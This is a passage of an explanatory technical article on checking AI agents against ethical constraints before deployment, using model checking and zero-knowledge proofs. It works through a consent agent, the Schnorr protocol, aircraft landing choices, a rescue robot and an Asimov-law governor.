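# Model checking and zero-knowledge proofs for verifying ethical constraints in AI agents before deployment

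## What it means to prove an ethical constraint before deployment

Model checking is an automatic method for proving that a system obeys a stated rule in every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system allows. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The two methods developed in different parts of computer science. Engineers use model checking on chip designs, communication protocols and control software, and zero-knowledge proofs in blockchains, private authentication and electronic voting. Researchers have begun to apply both to AI agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment, to show before deployment that an agent obeys an ethical constraint.

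Both methods are decades old. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic, which describes the order of events, into program verification in 1977. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson then formulated model checking, as did Joseph Sifakis independently, according to *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models* (2020). Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. The ethical application came much later. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) says that researchers had only recently begun to apply formal verification to ethical questions.

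Ethical constraints need to be verified before deployment because some mistakes cannot be undone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, gives the examples of a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorised payment. A monitor that watches the agent while it runs can block some such actions, and the survey rates runtime monitoring as the most mature form of protection. But it offers little to a hospital or regulator that has to decide whether the agent may start at all. Charisi and colleagues compare that decision to the licensing of surgeons, drivers and dangerous machinery, and they name three groups who need the assurance: designers, users, and regulators together with insurers. Cryptography is needed because designers can usually inspect the agent themselves, but the other groups often cannot.

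The people who write a constraint decide what makes it ethical. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, adopt philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicitly ethical systems, which make ethical choices because of how people designed them, and explicitly ethical systems, which weigh right and wrong as part of each decision. For explicitly ethical systems, they identify two kinds of property that a verifier can state formally. The first is that the program correctly implements its ethical theory, for instance by always choosing the option the theory ranks as least bad. The second is that the program picks the correct action in particular scenarios where people have agreed on what that is. "It always does the right thing" is not a usable specification, because many dilemmas have no agreed answer.

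### The four parts of a proof

Any such proof needs a system, a formal model of it, a specification and a check.

The system is what will run, including the code, the tools it can call and perhaps a trained network. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and the transitions between them. It is usually a Kripke structure, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of starting states, a transition relation, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. Dantas and colleagues explain that, for a language-model agent, a state might record the task, the memory and the history of tool calls, a transition is an action, and the labels record safety-relevant facts, such as whether the user has logged in or whether the agent has exposed personal data.

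The specification is the constraint, written in a formal language with one exact meaning. The check is a procedure that decides whether the model satisfies the specification, either by deductive proof or by automatic search, as in model checking. *Model checking* (2019) notes that the checker is useful even before anyone has written down everything the system ought to do. A developer can check one rule now and others later.

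### The consent agent

A small example is enough to show all four parts. Consider an agent whose task requires it to delete some of a person's files, and which has to ask the person first. Its formal model has five states. In Request, the task has arrived and the agent has asked nobody. In Wait2 and Wait1 the agent has put the question and is waiting. In Act it carries out the deletion, and in Stop it gives up. There are eight transitions:

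- Request leads to Wait2.
- Wait2 leads to Wait1, Act or Stop.
- Wait1 leads to Act or Stop.
- Act leads back to Act, and Stop leads back to Stop.

The self-loops on Act and Stop are a technical convenience. They keep a finished agent in its final state forever, because the logic below concerns infinite sequences of states, called runs. The model also needs two labels, Wait and Act. Wait is true only in the states Wait2 and Wait1, so when it is true, the agent has asked a person. Act is true only in the state of that name.

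Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) defines X p to mean that p holds at the next step, F p that it holds at some future time, and G p that it holds at all future times. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds at some point and p holds continually until then. With ¬ for "not", two constraints on the consent agent can be written as formulas.

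The asking rule is that the agent never acts before asking:

¬((¬Wait) U Act)

The expression inside the outer brackets describes the bad behaviour, a run that reaches Act without first passing through a waiting state. The outer ¬ forbids it. A run that never reaches Act satisfies the rule automatically, because the "until" condition inside the brackets holds only if Act happens.

The waiting rule is that the agent never waits for ever:

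¬(F G Wait)

Here F G Wait means that from some point onwards the agent is always waiting, and the ¬ again forbids it.

The asking rule needs the operator U because it concerns the history of the run, and temporal logic is designed to express such constraints. Dantas and colleagues give a simpler formula for a related constraint, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which forbids access to data in any state where the agent is not authenticated. That formula works because the agent remains authenticated during the access. Waiting ends the moment the agent acts, so a rule of the same form, "whenever the agent acts, it is waiting", would be violated by every run in which the agent does its job.

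The notation does not mark either rule as ethical. Berrang and colleagues use the same pattern, F G Wait, to study the handshake that opens a network connection between two computers.

The consent agent has so few transitions that one can list its runs by hand. There are four.

| Run | Asking rule | Waiting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Request, Wait2, Act, Act, … | obeyed: Wait comes before Act | obeyed: waiting ends after one step |
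| Request, Wait2, Stop, Stop, … | obeyed: no Act | obeyed: waiting ends after one step |
| Request, Wait2, Wait1, Act, Act, … | obeyed: Wait comes before Act | obeyed: waiting ends after two steps |
| Request, Wait2, Wait1, Stop, Stop, … | obeyed: no Act | obeyed: waiting ends after two steps |

So the model satisfies both rules, and this is a mathematical proof. It guarantees less than the agent's name suggests, because neither rule mentions the person's answer. The agent can move from Wait2 to Act whether the person has agreed, refused or not yet looked at the message, so an agent that asks and then deletes the files regardless passes both checks. To rule that out, the developer would have to add a label Yes to the model and require ¬((¬Yes) U Act). A checker cannot detect the omission, because it compares the model with the formula and not with what the developer meant. Even experienced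 researchers have made mistakes in writing such rules. If the formula has the wrong meaning, nobody should rely on a pass even from a correct checker, and Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

### How the checker searches

Listing runs by hand soon becomes impractical, and most models have infinitely many runs. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how a model checker instead tests whether the set of all behaviours the system can produce overlaps with the set of all behaviours that break the rule. If the sets don't overlap, the rule holds.

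To do this, the checker translates the negated rule into a small automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and recognises whether it breaks the rule. The automaton for the asking rule has three conditions, "not yet asked", "asked" and "broken", and starts in the first. A waiting state moves it to "asked", where it stays. An Act while it is in "not yet asked" moves it to "broken". The checker runs the model and automaton side by side and explores every reachable pair of model state and automaton condition. The only move from Request with "not yet asked" is to Wait2 with "asked". The automaton then stays in "asked" while the model goes through Wait1, Act and Stop. The search ends after five pairs, and the rule holds because none of them contains "broken".

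Suppose a programmer adds a ninth transition, from Request to Act, perhaps as a shortcut for urgent tasks. The search immediately finds a new pair, Act with "broken", and the checker reports failure and returns the run that led there.

Request, Act, Act, …

A counterexample is a run that breaks the specification. It shows the programmer which path to close, so *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models* recommends counterexamples as a debugging tool for large systems.

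The waiting rule needs a different search because only an infinite run can break it. An infinite run of a finite model must revisit states, so an agent can wait forever only if the model contains a loop of waiting states that is reachable from the start. The consent agent's only loops are the self-loops on Act and Stop, which are not waiting states, so the rule holds. If the programmer had given Wait1 a self-loop so that the agent could keep waiting for a slow reply, the checker would have returned a counterexample: Request, Wait2, then Wait1 repeated forever.

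An observer who sees only a finite stretch of a run can detect a violation of the asking rule but not of the waiting rule. The asking rule is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. Once Request and Act have occurred in that order, the rule is broken, and nothing later can change that. The waiting rule is a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens (here, that the waiting ends). However long the agent has waited, it might still stop waiting at the next step.

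### Why testing is not enough, and why it is still necessary

Testing observes only a sample of a system's runs, and the sample can miss a violation. Suppose the faulty agent takes its shortcut from Request to Act once in 10,000 runs. A tester who makes 1,000 independent runs will see no violation with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, and would need some 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The model checker finds the fault in the first step of its search because it follows every transition, however rarely the agent takes it. Testing does even worse on the waiting rule, because every test ends after a finite time and so cannot show that an agent would have waited for ever.

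On the other hand, a test runs the real system, and a model checker never does. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* states that every guarantee of this kind depends on the actual execution respecting the model. If the deployed program contains a route to the deletion command that the five-state model leaves out, the agent can still delete the files even though the proof is correct. Charisi and colleagues accept that testing is less exhaustive than formal proof, but they hold that it can cover many more scenarios and is likely to be crucial wherever real devices and real surroundings are involved. Model checking therefore catches rare paths through the design, while testing can catch a design that does not match the machine.

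### Certificates and the state explosion

An outsider who doubts the result can repeat the search. Often the search can also produce a certificate, which lets someone else confirm the result with less work than it took to find.

For the asking rule, a suitable certificate is a set of states that includes every state the agent can be in before it has asked. In the consent agent, this set is {Request}. The outsider checks three facts: the set contains the starting state, it does not contain Act, and every transition from a state in the set leads either back into the set or to a waiting state. Together these facts imply the rule, because a run stays inside the set, and so cannot reach Act, until it reaches a waiting state. With the shortcut added, the third check fails because Request now leads to Act. For the waiting rule, the certificate can be a ranking function, which assigns each state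 a number that bounds the remaining wait.

Berrang and colleagues require two things of a certificate. No valid certificate may exist for a system that breaks its specification, and anyone who holds a certificate must be able to check it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. They do not require every system that meets its specification to have a certificate, so an agent may be compliant even if the developer's method fails to produce one.

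The search is the difficult part. For computation tree logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that describes branching futures, checking takes time proportional to the size of the model. *Exact Synthesis of Reversible Logic Circuits using Model Checking* (2017) points out that this description can mislead, because the model grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system, a problem called state explosion. Thirty yes-or-no variables allow more than a billion states. Ten independent consent agents running in parallel have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint states, and twenty have about 95 trillion.

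The number of states a model checker must consider grows exponentially with the length of a language-model agent's plan. Dantas and colleagues found that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas software-engineering tasks can need more than a hundred. Tools that check a workflow fixed in advance scale considerably better. Classical model checking also requires a finite model. For programs in general, Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that always answers correctly.

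### Convincing someone who may not see the agent

So far, everyone involved has been able to read the model. A company may object to this because its agent's design may be a trade secret or may help an attacker find weaknesses. The company could publish the certificate {Request} without much loss, but an outsider also needs the list of transitions out of Request to check it, and the company wants to keep that list secret.

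The remedy begins with a commitment, a short public value that fixes a secret object. A commitment must be hiding, so that the public value reveals nothing about the object, and binding, so that the company cannot later claim that the value stood for a different object. Without the binding property, the company could prove something about a harmless agent and deploy another under the same name. Once the commitment is public, the company gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed object has the required property. The company, which holds the secret, is the prover, and the regulator is the verifier.

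The protocol that cryptographer Claus Schnorr published around 1990 illustrates the mechanism, and small numbers make it possible to follow by hand. The prover claims to know a secret exponent. All multiplication is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. The base, or generator, is 2. Its powers take eleven different values before returning to 1 (2¹¹ = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1), so exponents count modulo 11. The secret exponent is 7, so the prover publishes 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

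1. The prover picks a random number for one-time use, called a nonce. Here it is 4. The prover sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, here 3, and sends it.
3. The prover answers with the nonce plus the challenge times the secret: 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.

The verifier now compares two numbers. The first is 2 raised to the response, 2³ = 8. The second is the prover's opening message times the public value raised to the challenge, 16 × 13³. Since 13³ leaves a remainder of 12, this becomes 16 × 12 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 8. The two numbers match, so the verifier accepts without ever having seen 7. They had to match because 2^(4 + 3 × 7) and 2⁴ × (2⁷)³ are the same number.

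*Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017) specifies an equivalent protocol, with a minus sign in the response and a matching change in the check. In the toy example, anyone can recover the exponent 7 by trying eleven exponents. Real versions use either a modulus of at least 2,048 bits or an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a feasible way to compute the exponent from the public value in these versions.

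Three properties make this a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that a prover who knows the secret always passes, as the algebra guarantees.

Soundness means that a prover who does not know the secret passes only with negligible probability. Suppose that the prover, having sent 16, could answer two different challenges, 3 and 5. The answer to 3 is 3, and the answer to 5 is 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. The answers differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so twice the secret must equal 3 modulo 11, and the only such number is 7. Anyone who can answer two challenges can therefore compute the secret. A cheat who cannot compute it can prepare for at most one challenge, and passes only if the verifier picks that one. The chance of this is 1 in 11 in the toy case, and 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ with the 160-bit challenges that Hao gives as an example. Hao also warns that if a prover's random number generator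 repeats a nonce, anyone who sees both answers can compute the secret in the same way.

Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. This holds because anyone can write a convincing record of the exchange without the secret. For example, a forger can choose the challenge 3 and the response 5 first, then calculate that the opening message must be 18, because 18 × 12 = 216 and 2⁵ = 32 both leave remainder 9. The record "18, 3, 5" passes the check even though the forger never used the secret, 7. If the forger draws the challenge and the response at random, forged records look exactly like real ones, so a real record cannot contain information about the secret. This method does not help a cheat in a live exchange, where the opening message has to arrive before the verifier chooses the challenge. The zero-knowledge guarantee assumes that the verifier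 chooses honestly at random, and Hao states it with that condition.

*Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a draft specification for internet use, treats Schnorr's protocol as the simplest member of a family of protocols with the same three messages. The proof also does not need a live exchange. If the prover computes the challenge by applying a cryptographic hash function to the opening message and the public value, nobody can choose the challenge beforehand, and the proof becomes a file that any number of regulators can check in their own time. Hao's version lets the hash include context, such as an expiry date, which ties the proof to one occasion.

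A commitment to an agent also needs a random number. Without one, anyone who guesses that the secret is 7 can confirm the guess by computing 2⁷, and a guess at a simple transition table would be just as easy to confirm. A Pedersen commitment prevents this by using the random number as the exponent of a second generator. If the second generator is 3, a commitment to 7 with the random number 2 is 2⁷ × 3², which leaves a remainder of 2. A commitment to 5 with the random number 5 also leaves 2, and every other possible secret has some random number that produces the same value, so an outsider learns nothing about the secret from the commitment. Binding now depends on nobody knowing which power of 2 equals 3. In this toy example it is the eighth. In practice, the designers derive the second generator from a hash, as Orrù and Yun advise, so that nobody can know the corresponding power.

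To prove a constraint without revealing the agent, the prover writes the agent's transitions as numbers, commits to them, and proves relations among the committed values, for instance that no transition leads from Request to Act. Berrang and colleagues have built what they describe as the first system to combine model checking and zero-knowledge proofs in this way.

Model checking determines whether the system satisfies the rule. A prover who already has that result can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince someone who isn't allowed to see the system. The zero-knowledge proof is unnecessary if the regulator is allowed to read the model, and there is nothing to prove if nobody has found a certificate.

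### Two meanings of soundness

"Soundness" means different things in model checking and zero-knowledge proofs, and Berrang and colleagues warn readers not to conflate the two. A model checker is sound if it never passes a system that violates the specification. A zero-knowledge proof is sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted, a guarantee that usually assumes a limit on the prover's computing power.

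The checker and the proof system can each be unsound while the other is sound. A defective checker that skips the transitions out of the starting state would pass the consent agent with the shortcut from Request to Act. The company could then give a valid zero-knowledge proof of the statement "this checker passed the committed agent". The statement is true and the cryptography is sound, but the agent still deletes files without asking. Conversely, a correct checker may reject the agent, but if the company uses very short challenges, it can retry until the verifier accepts a forged proof. A regulator who hears that a proof is "sound" therefore has to ask about both the checker and the proof system.

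Completeness divides in the same way. An honest prover with a valid certificate can always convince the verifier, but the method that searches for certificates may be incomplete and find none for an agent that obeys every rule. As Berrang and colleagues point out, the absence of a proof therefore does not show that the agent breaks a rule.

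## An aircraft and a robot that must choose the least bad option

An aircraft running out of fuel may have nowhere to land without causing harm. Flat prohibitions, such as a rule that an agent never acts before asking, are of little use there because every available plan may break one. The aircraft needs a ranking of harms, and a verifier has to show that the controlling program follows it. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proves that such a program carries out the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

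Roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed the ethical governor for military aircraft. It evaluates each plan before execution and prohibits any that breaks an ethical constraint. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 conference paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, builds on this design and moves the governor inside the agent. This agent may violate an ethical principle, but only when no available option is more ethical.

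### Belief-desire-intention agents and ETHAN

The aircraft's control software has two layers. The lower layer follows routes and works the controls, and certification authorities are already familiar with this kind of software from ordinary aircraft. The upper layer is an agent that makes the high-level decisions, and the verification covers only this agent.

The agent is a belief-desire-intention program. The terms come from a philosophical account of how people act for reasons, but here they name data structures. A belief is a stored, possibly false statement about the aircraft or its surroundings. A desire is a long-term goal, such as completing the mission. An intention is a goal the agent is currently pursuing, together with the remaining steps.

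The programmer also supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. The goal of completing the mission triggers the take-off plan. Its guard requires the agent to believe that all is well and that it has a route, and its body passes the route to the lower layer. In each cycle, the agent reads the sensors, updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose trigger and guard match, and performs the next step. If the brakes fail, the agent no longer believes that all is well, so it can't select the take-off plan. A checker can therefore inspect the reasons for every decision as well as the decision itself.

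ETHAN, the language that Dennis and colleagues built for ethical agents, extends an older language of this type called Gwendolen. It treats the programmer's own plans as ethical by default. For the aircraft, the 2013 paper assumes that earlier verification has shown these plans to obey the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules that pilots follow. The ethical comparison begins only when the ordinary plans run out:

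1. The agent records each plan it tries for a goal and does not try the same one twice.
2. When no plan is left, it sends an external planner the goal and a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the current situation.
3. The planner returns new plans. Each carries an annotation, a list of the concerns that the plan risks violating.
4. The agent compares the annotations and executes the least bad plan.

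The planner receives the list of concerns but not their ranking, because the designers preferred to keep the agent's policy private. They wrote a fixed set of annotated plans for each test scenario instead of building a general planner. Before writing the plans, they talked with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

### Ranking principles and comparing plans

In this framework, an ethical principle is a statement the agent ought to keep true, such as that nobody comes to harm. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each one. Two principles can rank equally.

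The example policy has four principles. Harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft, and damaging property. Dennis and Fisher restate the policy in their 2024 paper as f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, where f₄ stands for property and f₁ for people, which a reader could misread as putting property first. The 2013 paper uses the same sequence and explains that the principles at the property end are more ethical to violate. Few property owners would agree that damaging the aircraft is worse than damaging their property, but the policy is only an illustration.

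The developer must translate principles this general before a program can apply them. Moving ten metres to the left may injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but harm nobody when it is in the air, so the developer writes a separate list for each phase of flight. Each list names concrete outcomes and ranks them, with a higher number for a worse outcome.

To compare two plans, the agent first looks at the gravest violation in each annotation. The plan whose gravest violation has the lower rank is more ethical. If those ranks are equal, the plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical. If the numbers are also equal, the agent compares the plans at the next rank down. Plans that match at every rank count as equally ethical.

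The low-fuel scenario of 2013 shows the rule at work. The aircraft has found no safe site, and the planner offers three others.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | people (5), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |

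The aircraft rules out the field with people first because only that site has a rank 5 violation. The other two sites tie at rank 4. At rank 3, the power-line field has a violation and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road.

If the road were closed, the aircraft would choose the power lines, with four violations, over the people, with two, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a graver one. The rule also ignores degree and likelihood. An annotation records only that a plan risks violating a concern, so a remote chance of hitting a person counts as much as a certainty, and as worse than the certain loss of a power line.

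### Every combination of landing sites

Dennis and Fisher describe a version of the emergency landing with four possible sites, judged by the four general principles. Landing in an empty field violates none of them. Landing on the road or in the field with power lines violates the principle about property, and landing in the field with people violates the principle about people. Each site may or may not be available, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

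| Sites available | Combinations | Least bad landing |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| No empty field, but the road, the power-line field or both | 6 | Road or power-line field |
| Only the field with people | 1 | Field with people |
| None | 1 | No plan to choose |

The researchers used model checking to examine the agent's behaviour for any combination of these plans. They confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it has no empty field. Under these four principles alone, the road and the field with power lines count as equally bad, although a pilot would probably see a difference. The more detailed list in the low-fuel scenario does distinguish between them.

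The developers decided in advance where the aircraft should land in each case. A failure could have meant that the code was wrong or that the principles were in the wrong order.

### Running the agent's own program

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) runs the agent's program itself, whereas most model checkers analyse a separately written description of it. AJPF belongs to the MCAPL framework, whose other main part is a toolkit for writing agent-language interpreters in Java. An ETHAN agent runs in such an interpreter, which runs on Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in an execution and continue differently. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, point out that running the program directly removes a level of modelling, so the results apply to the real program.

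The search treats the outside world as a source of inputs. The agent runs until it needs information, such as whether its last manoeuvre worked. A small environment program, which the verifier writes, supplies one possible answer, and the agent continues until it finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. AJPF then goes back to the most recent input, supplies another answer and lets the agent continue. The search ends when no untried answers are left. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) compares this to exhaustive testing.

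While the agent runs, AJPF checks it against a specification in temporal logic with an extra operator B, which means "the agent believes". The operator lets a verifier write rules about the agent's reasons. Dennis and colleagues used it in 2013 for a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. If the intruder keeps coming, the ordinary plans run out and the planner offers three more:

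- turn left, which violates the right-turn rule (rank 2);
- return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4);
- make an emergency landing, which breaks the 500-foot rule (rank 2) and risks collisions with objects on the ground (rank 3) and with an aircraft (rank 4).

The checker let each plan succeed or fail and let the intruder appear or disappear at any point. The researchers verified four formulas, one for each concern. The formula for objects on the ground is

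G(B concern(ground) ⇒ B others_violate(ground, aircraft))

In words, whenever the agent believes its chosen plan endangers objects on the ground, it also believes that every untried plan endangers either objects on the ground or an aircraft. The other three formulas follow the same pattern. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and explored 54 states.

These four formulas do not prove that the agent picks the least bad plan. After the left turn fails, two plans remain, and both risk a collision with an aircraft. An agent that chose the emergency landing would satisfy all four formulas, even though returning to base violates fewer concerns. The 2013 paper notes that further formulas of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

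The researchers also had to add beliefs to the agent solely so that the formulas could refer to them. They considered this undesirable because anything added to a program for verification can affect how it runs.

### A robot that predicts who will be harmed

The aircraft's annotations came from a list the researchers wrote by hand, while the 2015 robot study generated its annotations by simulation. That study examined a consequence engine, a type of governor that simulates every action open to a robot and records what would happen to each person and to the robot. The engine keeps only the actions that are best for the people and, among those, the ones that are best for the robot.

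Alan Winfield and colleagues had already tried the idea on small robots called e-pucks. One e-puck headed for a target while others, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. The first robot could save a human by driving into its path, which would make it swerve to avoid a collision. The robot succeeded every time when one human was in danger, but when there were two it rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

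Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine as an agent for AJPF and replaced the laboratory with a five-by-five grid, which kept the number of states finite. The hole was in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human moved towards the hole with probability one half. The researchers used AJPF to prove that the robot always reaches its target. They could not prove that no human ever falls in, because in some runs the hole lies between the robot and the human. They did prove the narrower statement that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in.

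They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell, but the second fell in 71.875 per cent of cases. This happened because the robot first moved to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it did not detect that a harmless first step would make a later rescue impossible. Dennis and colleagues explain that these percentages differ from those of the physical trials mainly because the grid is so crude.

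The researchers also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, and for each one the environment program could include or leave out any of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible annotations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for four actions. AJPF explored them all and found that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action would do so too. This result holds whatever the simulator predicts, but it does not show how many humans the robot will save.

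### A governor ordered by Asimov's laws

Bremner and colleagues applied the approach to humanoid robots. They gave the robots Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, under which a robot must keep humans from harm, obey human orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two. They describe the laws as a familiar ethical code to test with and do not recommend them.

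Their governor measures each simulated task against three laws. For the first law it measures how far the human stays from danger, for the second how close the robot gets to where it was ordered to go, and for the third how far the robot stays from danger. It compares two tasks by the first law, then by the second if they tie, and by the third if they still tie. Each law has a threshold, and two tasks that both meet it count as equal under that law. Walking distance or waiting time breaks any remaining tie.

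In the laboratory, one robot played a human and walked towards an object that the researchers had labelled dangerous. The governed robot extended the walker's path in a straight line to guess its destination. It then generated three points where it could intercept the walker and simulated going to each of them and to its own two ordinary destinations. Even when the governed robot had orders to go to the dangerous object, it intercepted the walker first and obeyed the order once the walker had stopped.

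For the verification, the researchers replaced the simulator with an environment program that supplied every possible result of every comparison. Comparing two tasks under one law has three possible results: the first task is better, the second is better, or they count as equal. Two tasks form one pair, so three laws give 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, so there are nine comparisons and 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The search was larger than this because the checker also varied the tie-breakers and the belief that the human was close to danger.

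| Tasks | Assumptions about comparisons | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none beyond strict tie-breakers | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | none beyond strict tie-breakers | unfinished | stopped after a week |
| 3 | consistent rankings | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The properties are based on the laws. If the governor chooses a task that leaves the robot further from its ordered destination than an alternative would, the alternative must put the human in more danger. If it chooses a task that puts the robot in more danger, the alternative must be worse under the first or second law.

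All these properties begin with "if the governor chooses", so a governor that never chose anything would satisfy them. Bremner and colleagues therefore checked that the governor eventually chooses a task. With three tasks and no further assumptions, this check quickly failed. The environment program could report that task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1. In that case no task is best, so the governor chooses nothing.

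Real distances cannot form such a circle. The researchers excluded it by assuming that the rankings are transitive, so if task 1 ranks above task 2 and task 2 ranks above task 3, then task 1 ranks above task 3. Of the 27 patterns that three tasks allow under one law, 19 satisfy this condition, which cuts the combinations for three laws from 19,683 to 6,859. The check then succeeded, but it relies on an assumption about the world that the model checker did not prove. Bremner and colleagues support the assumption with an informal mathematical argument.

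Two gaps remain between this result and the robot in the laboratory. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the governor generates three interception points, but in the rescue trials it compared five options. Five tasks form ten pairs, which gives 3³⁰ combinations under the three laws, about 206 trillion. The governor compares tasks two at a time, so the result probably extends to five, but someone still has to argue this on paper. The second gap is that the governor runs in Python, whereas AJPF checked an automatic translation into Java structures. The governor therefore lacks the direct link between checker and program that ETHAN has, and the researchers recommend building a model checker for Python.

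### When the annotations are wrong

Each of these proofs concerns a choice among plans as the annotations describe them. Suppose tall grass hides a family in a supposedly empty field, and the planner reports that landing there violates nothing. The aircraft would land on the family, yet the specification would still hold because the agent believed its plan was harmless. AJPF would pass the agent again if it were rechecked.

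The researchers accept this limit. Bremner and colleagues argue that one can show that an agent acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world. Such a proof is still useful to a regulator, because if the choice is provably correct for every set of annotations, an investigator can look for the fault in the sensors, the planner or the policy. The robot also carries an "ethical black box", a recorder that logs the measurements, beliefs and rules behind each decision, so the investigator can see which input was false.

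Prediction errors occurred even in the laboratory. The robot misjudged how long its movements would take and reached the walker from the side instead of on the planned path. The rescue still worked because the governor re-evaluated its options about once a second. To detect errors in the verifier's assumptions, Bremner and colleagues point to a method that generates both the environment program and a runtime monitor from one description. If the real world departs from that description, the monitor can report that the system is outside the conditions under which the proof holds.

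A learned planner makes annotations harder to trust. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says the ETHAN design allows for exceptional situations that may call for planning or learning methods that are inherently difficult to verify. The robot governor's proof can still hold with such a planner because it covers every possible result of the comparisons. The intruder check covers less because it fixed the three plans and their annotations and varied only whether the plans worked. Neither proof guarantees that the planner will propose a good plan. If the planner misses an empty field, the agent will correctly choose the least bad of the remaining sites. Bremner and colleagues concede that their interception points are unlikely to be the best possible and suggest using machine learning to find better ones. However, the learning method would need a single overall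 score, which they deliberately avoided in their governor.

A system might also learn the ranking. Dennis and Fisher suggest that it could learn its users' values, store them as explicit rules, and repeat the verification against standard scenarios whenever the rules change. For systems that learn ethical behaviour purely from data, they think formal verification may not yet be possible and suggest testing instead. Speed is an obstacle to repeating the verification after each rule change. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that model checkers could not then handle dynamic change in real time. A check of 54 states takes less than half a minute and could plausibly run between flights, but the three-task governor needed almost three days for a single property.

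Other researchers have since used methods other than agent programs. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) discusses the consequence engine as earlier work. It proposes Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to exact rules, for decisions that depend on risk. ETHAN's comparison rule does not include risk in this sense.

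Even perfect annotations do not help if the policy is wrong. The 2013 paper contains an accidental example, in a scenario where an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The aircraft can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into a manned aircraft. The paper's text rates hitting the manned aircraft as the gravest outcome, at 4, and damaging the unmanned aircraft as the least grave, at 1. The printed program has these numbers the other way round, presumably by mistake, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. With the printed numbers, the comparison rule would make the agent hit the manned aircraft, and a proof that it always follows its policy would still succeed.

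Dennis and Fisher draw the same distinction for the robot governor. They verified that it follows the ranking they gave it, but did not validate that the ranking matches the values of the people affected. They later built a smart home whose ethical rules looked reasonable but prevented it from evacuating people from a fire.

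## Checking the rules themselves for a smart home and a care robot

Dennis and Fisher gave a smart home control of the lights and the ability to order an evacuation. If a fire started after dark, the home's ethical reasoner ruled out evacuation. The reasoner applied its ethical theory correctly, but the fault came from how that theory combined with the developers' description of the house.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Juno, the agent system that ran the smart home and that AJPF can check. For ethical questions, Juno calls a software library named HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents). Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel built HERA to include several ethical theories, partly because an action that several theories accept is likely to be acceptable to more people (*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, 2017).

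For the fire, the developers used the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad consequences. Roughly, it tolerates harm as a side effect but never as a means.

### The house that would not evacuate

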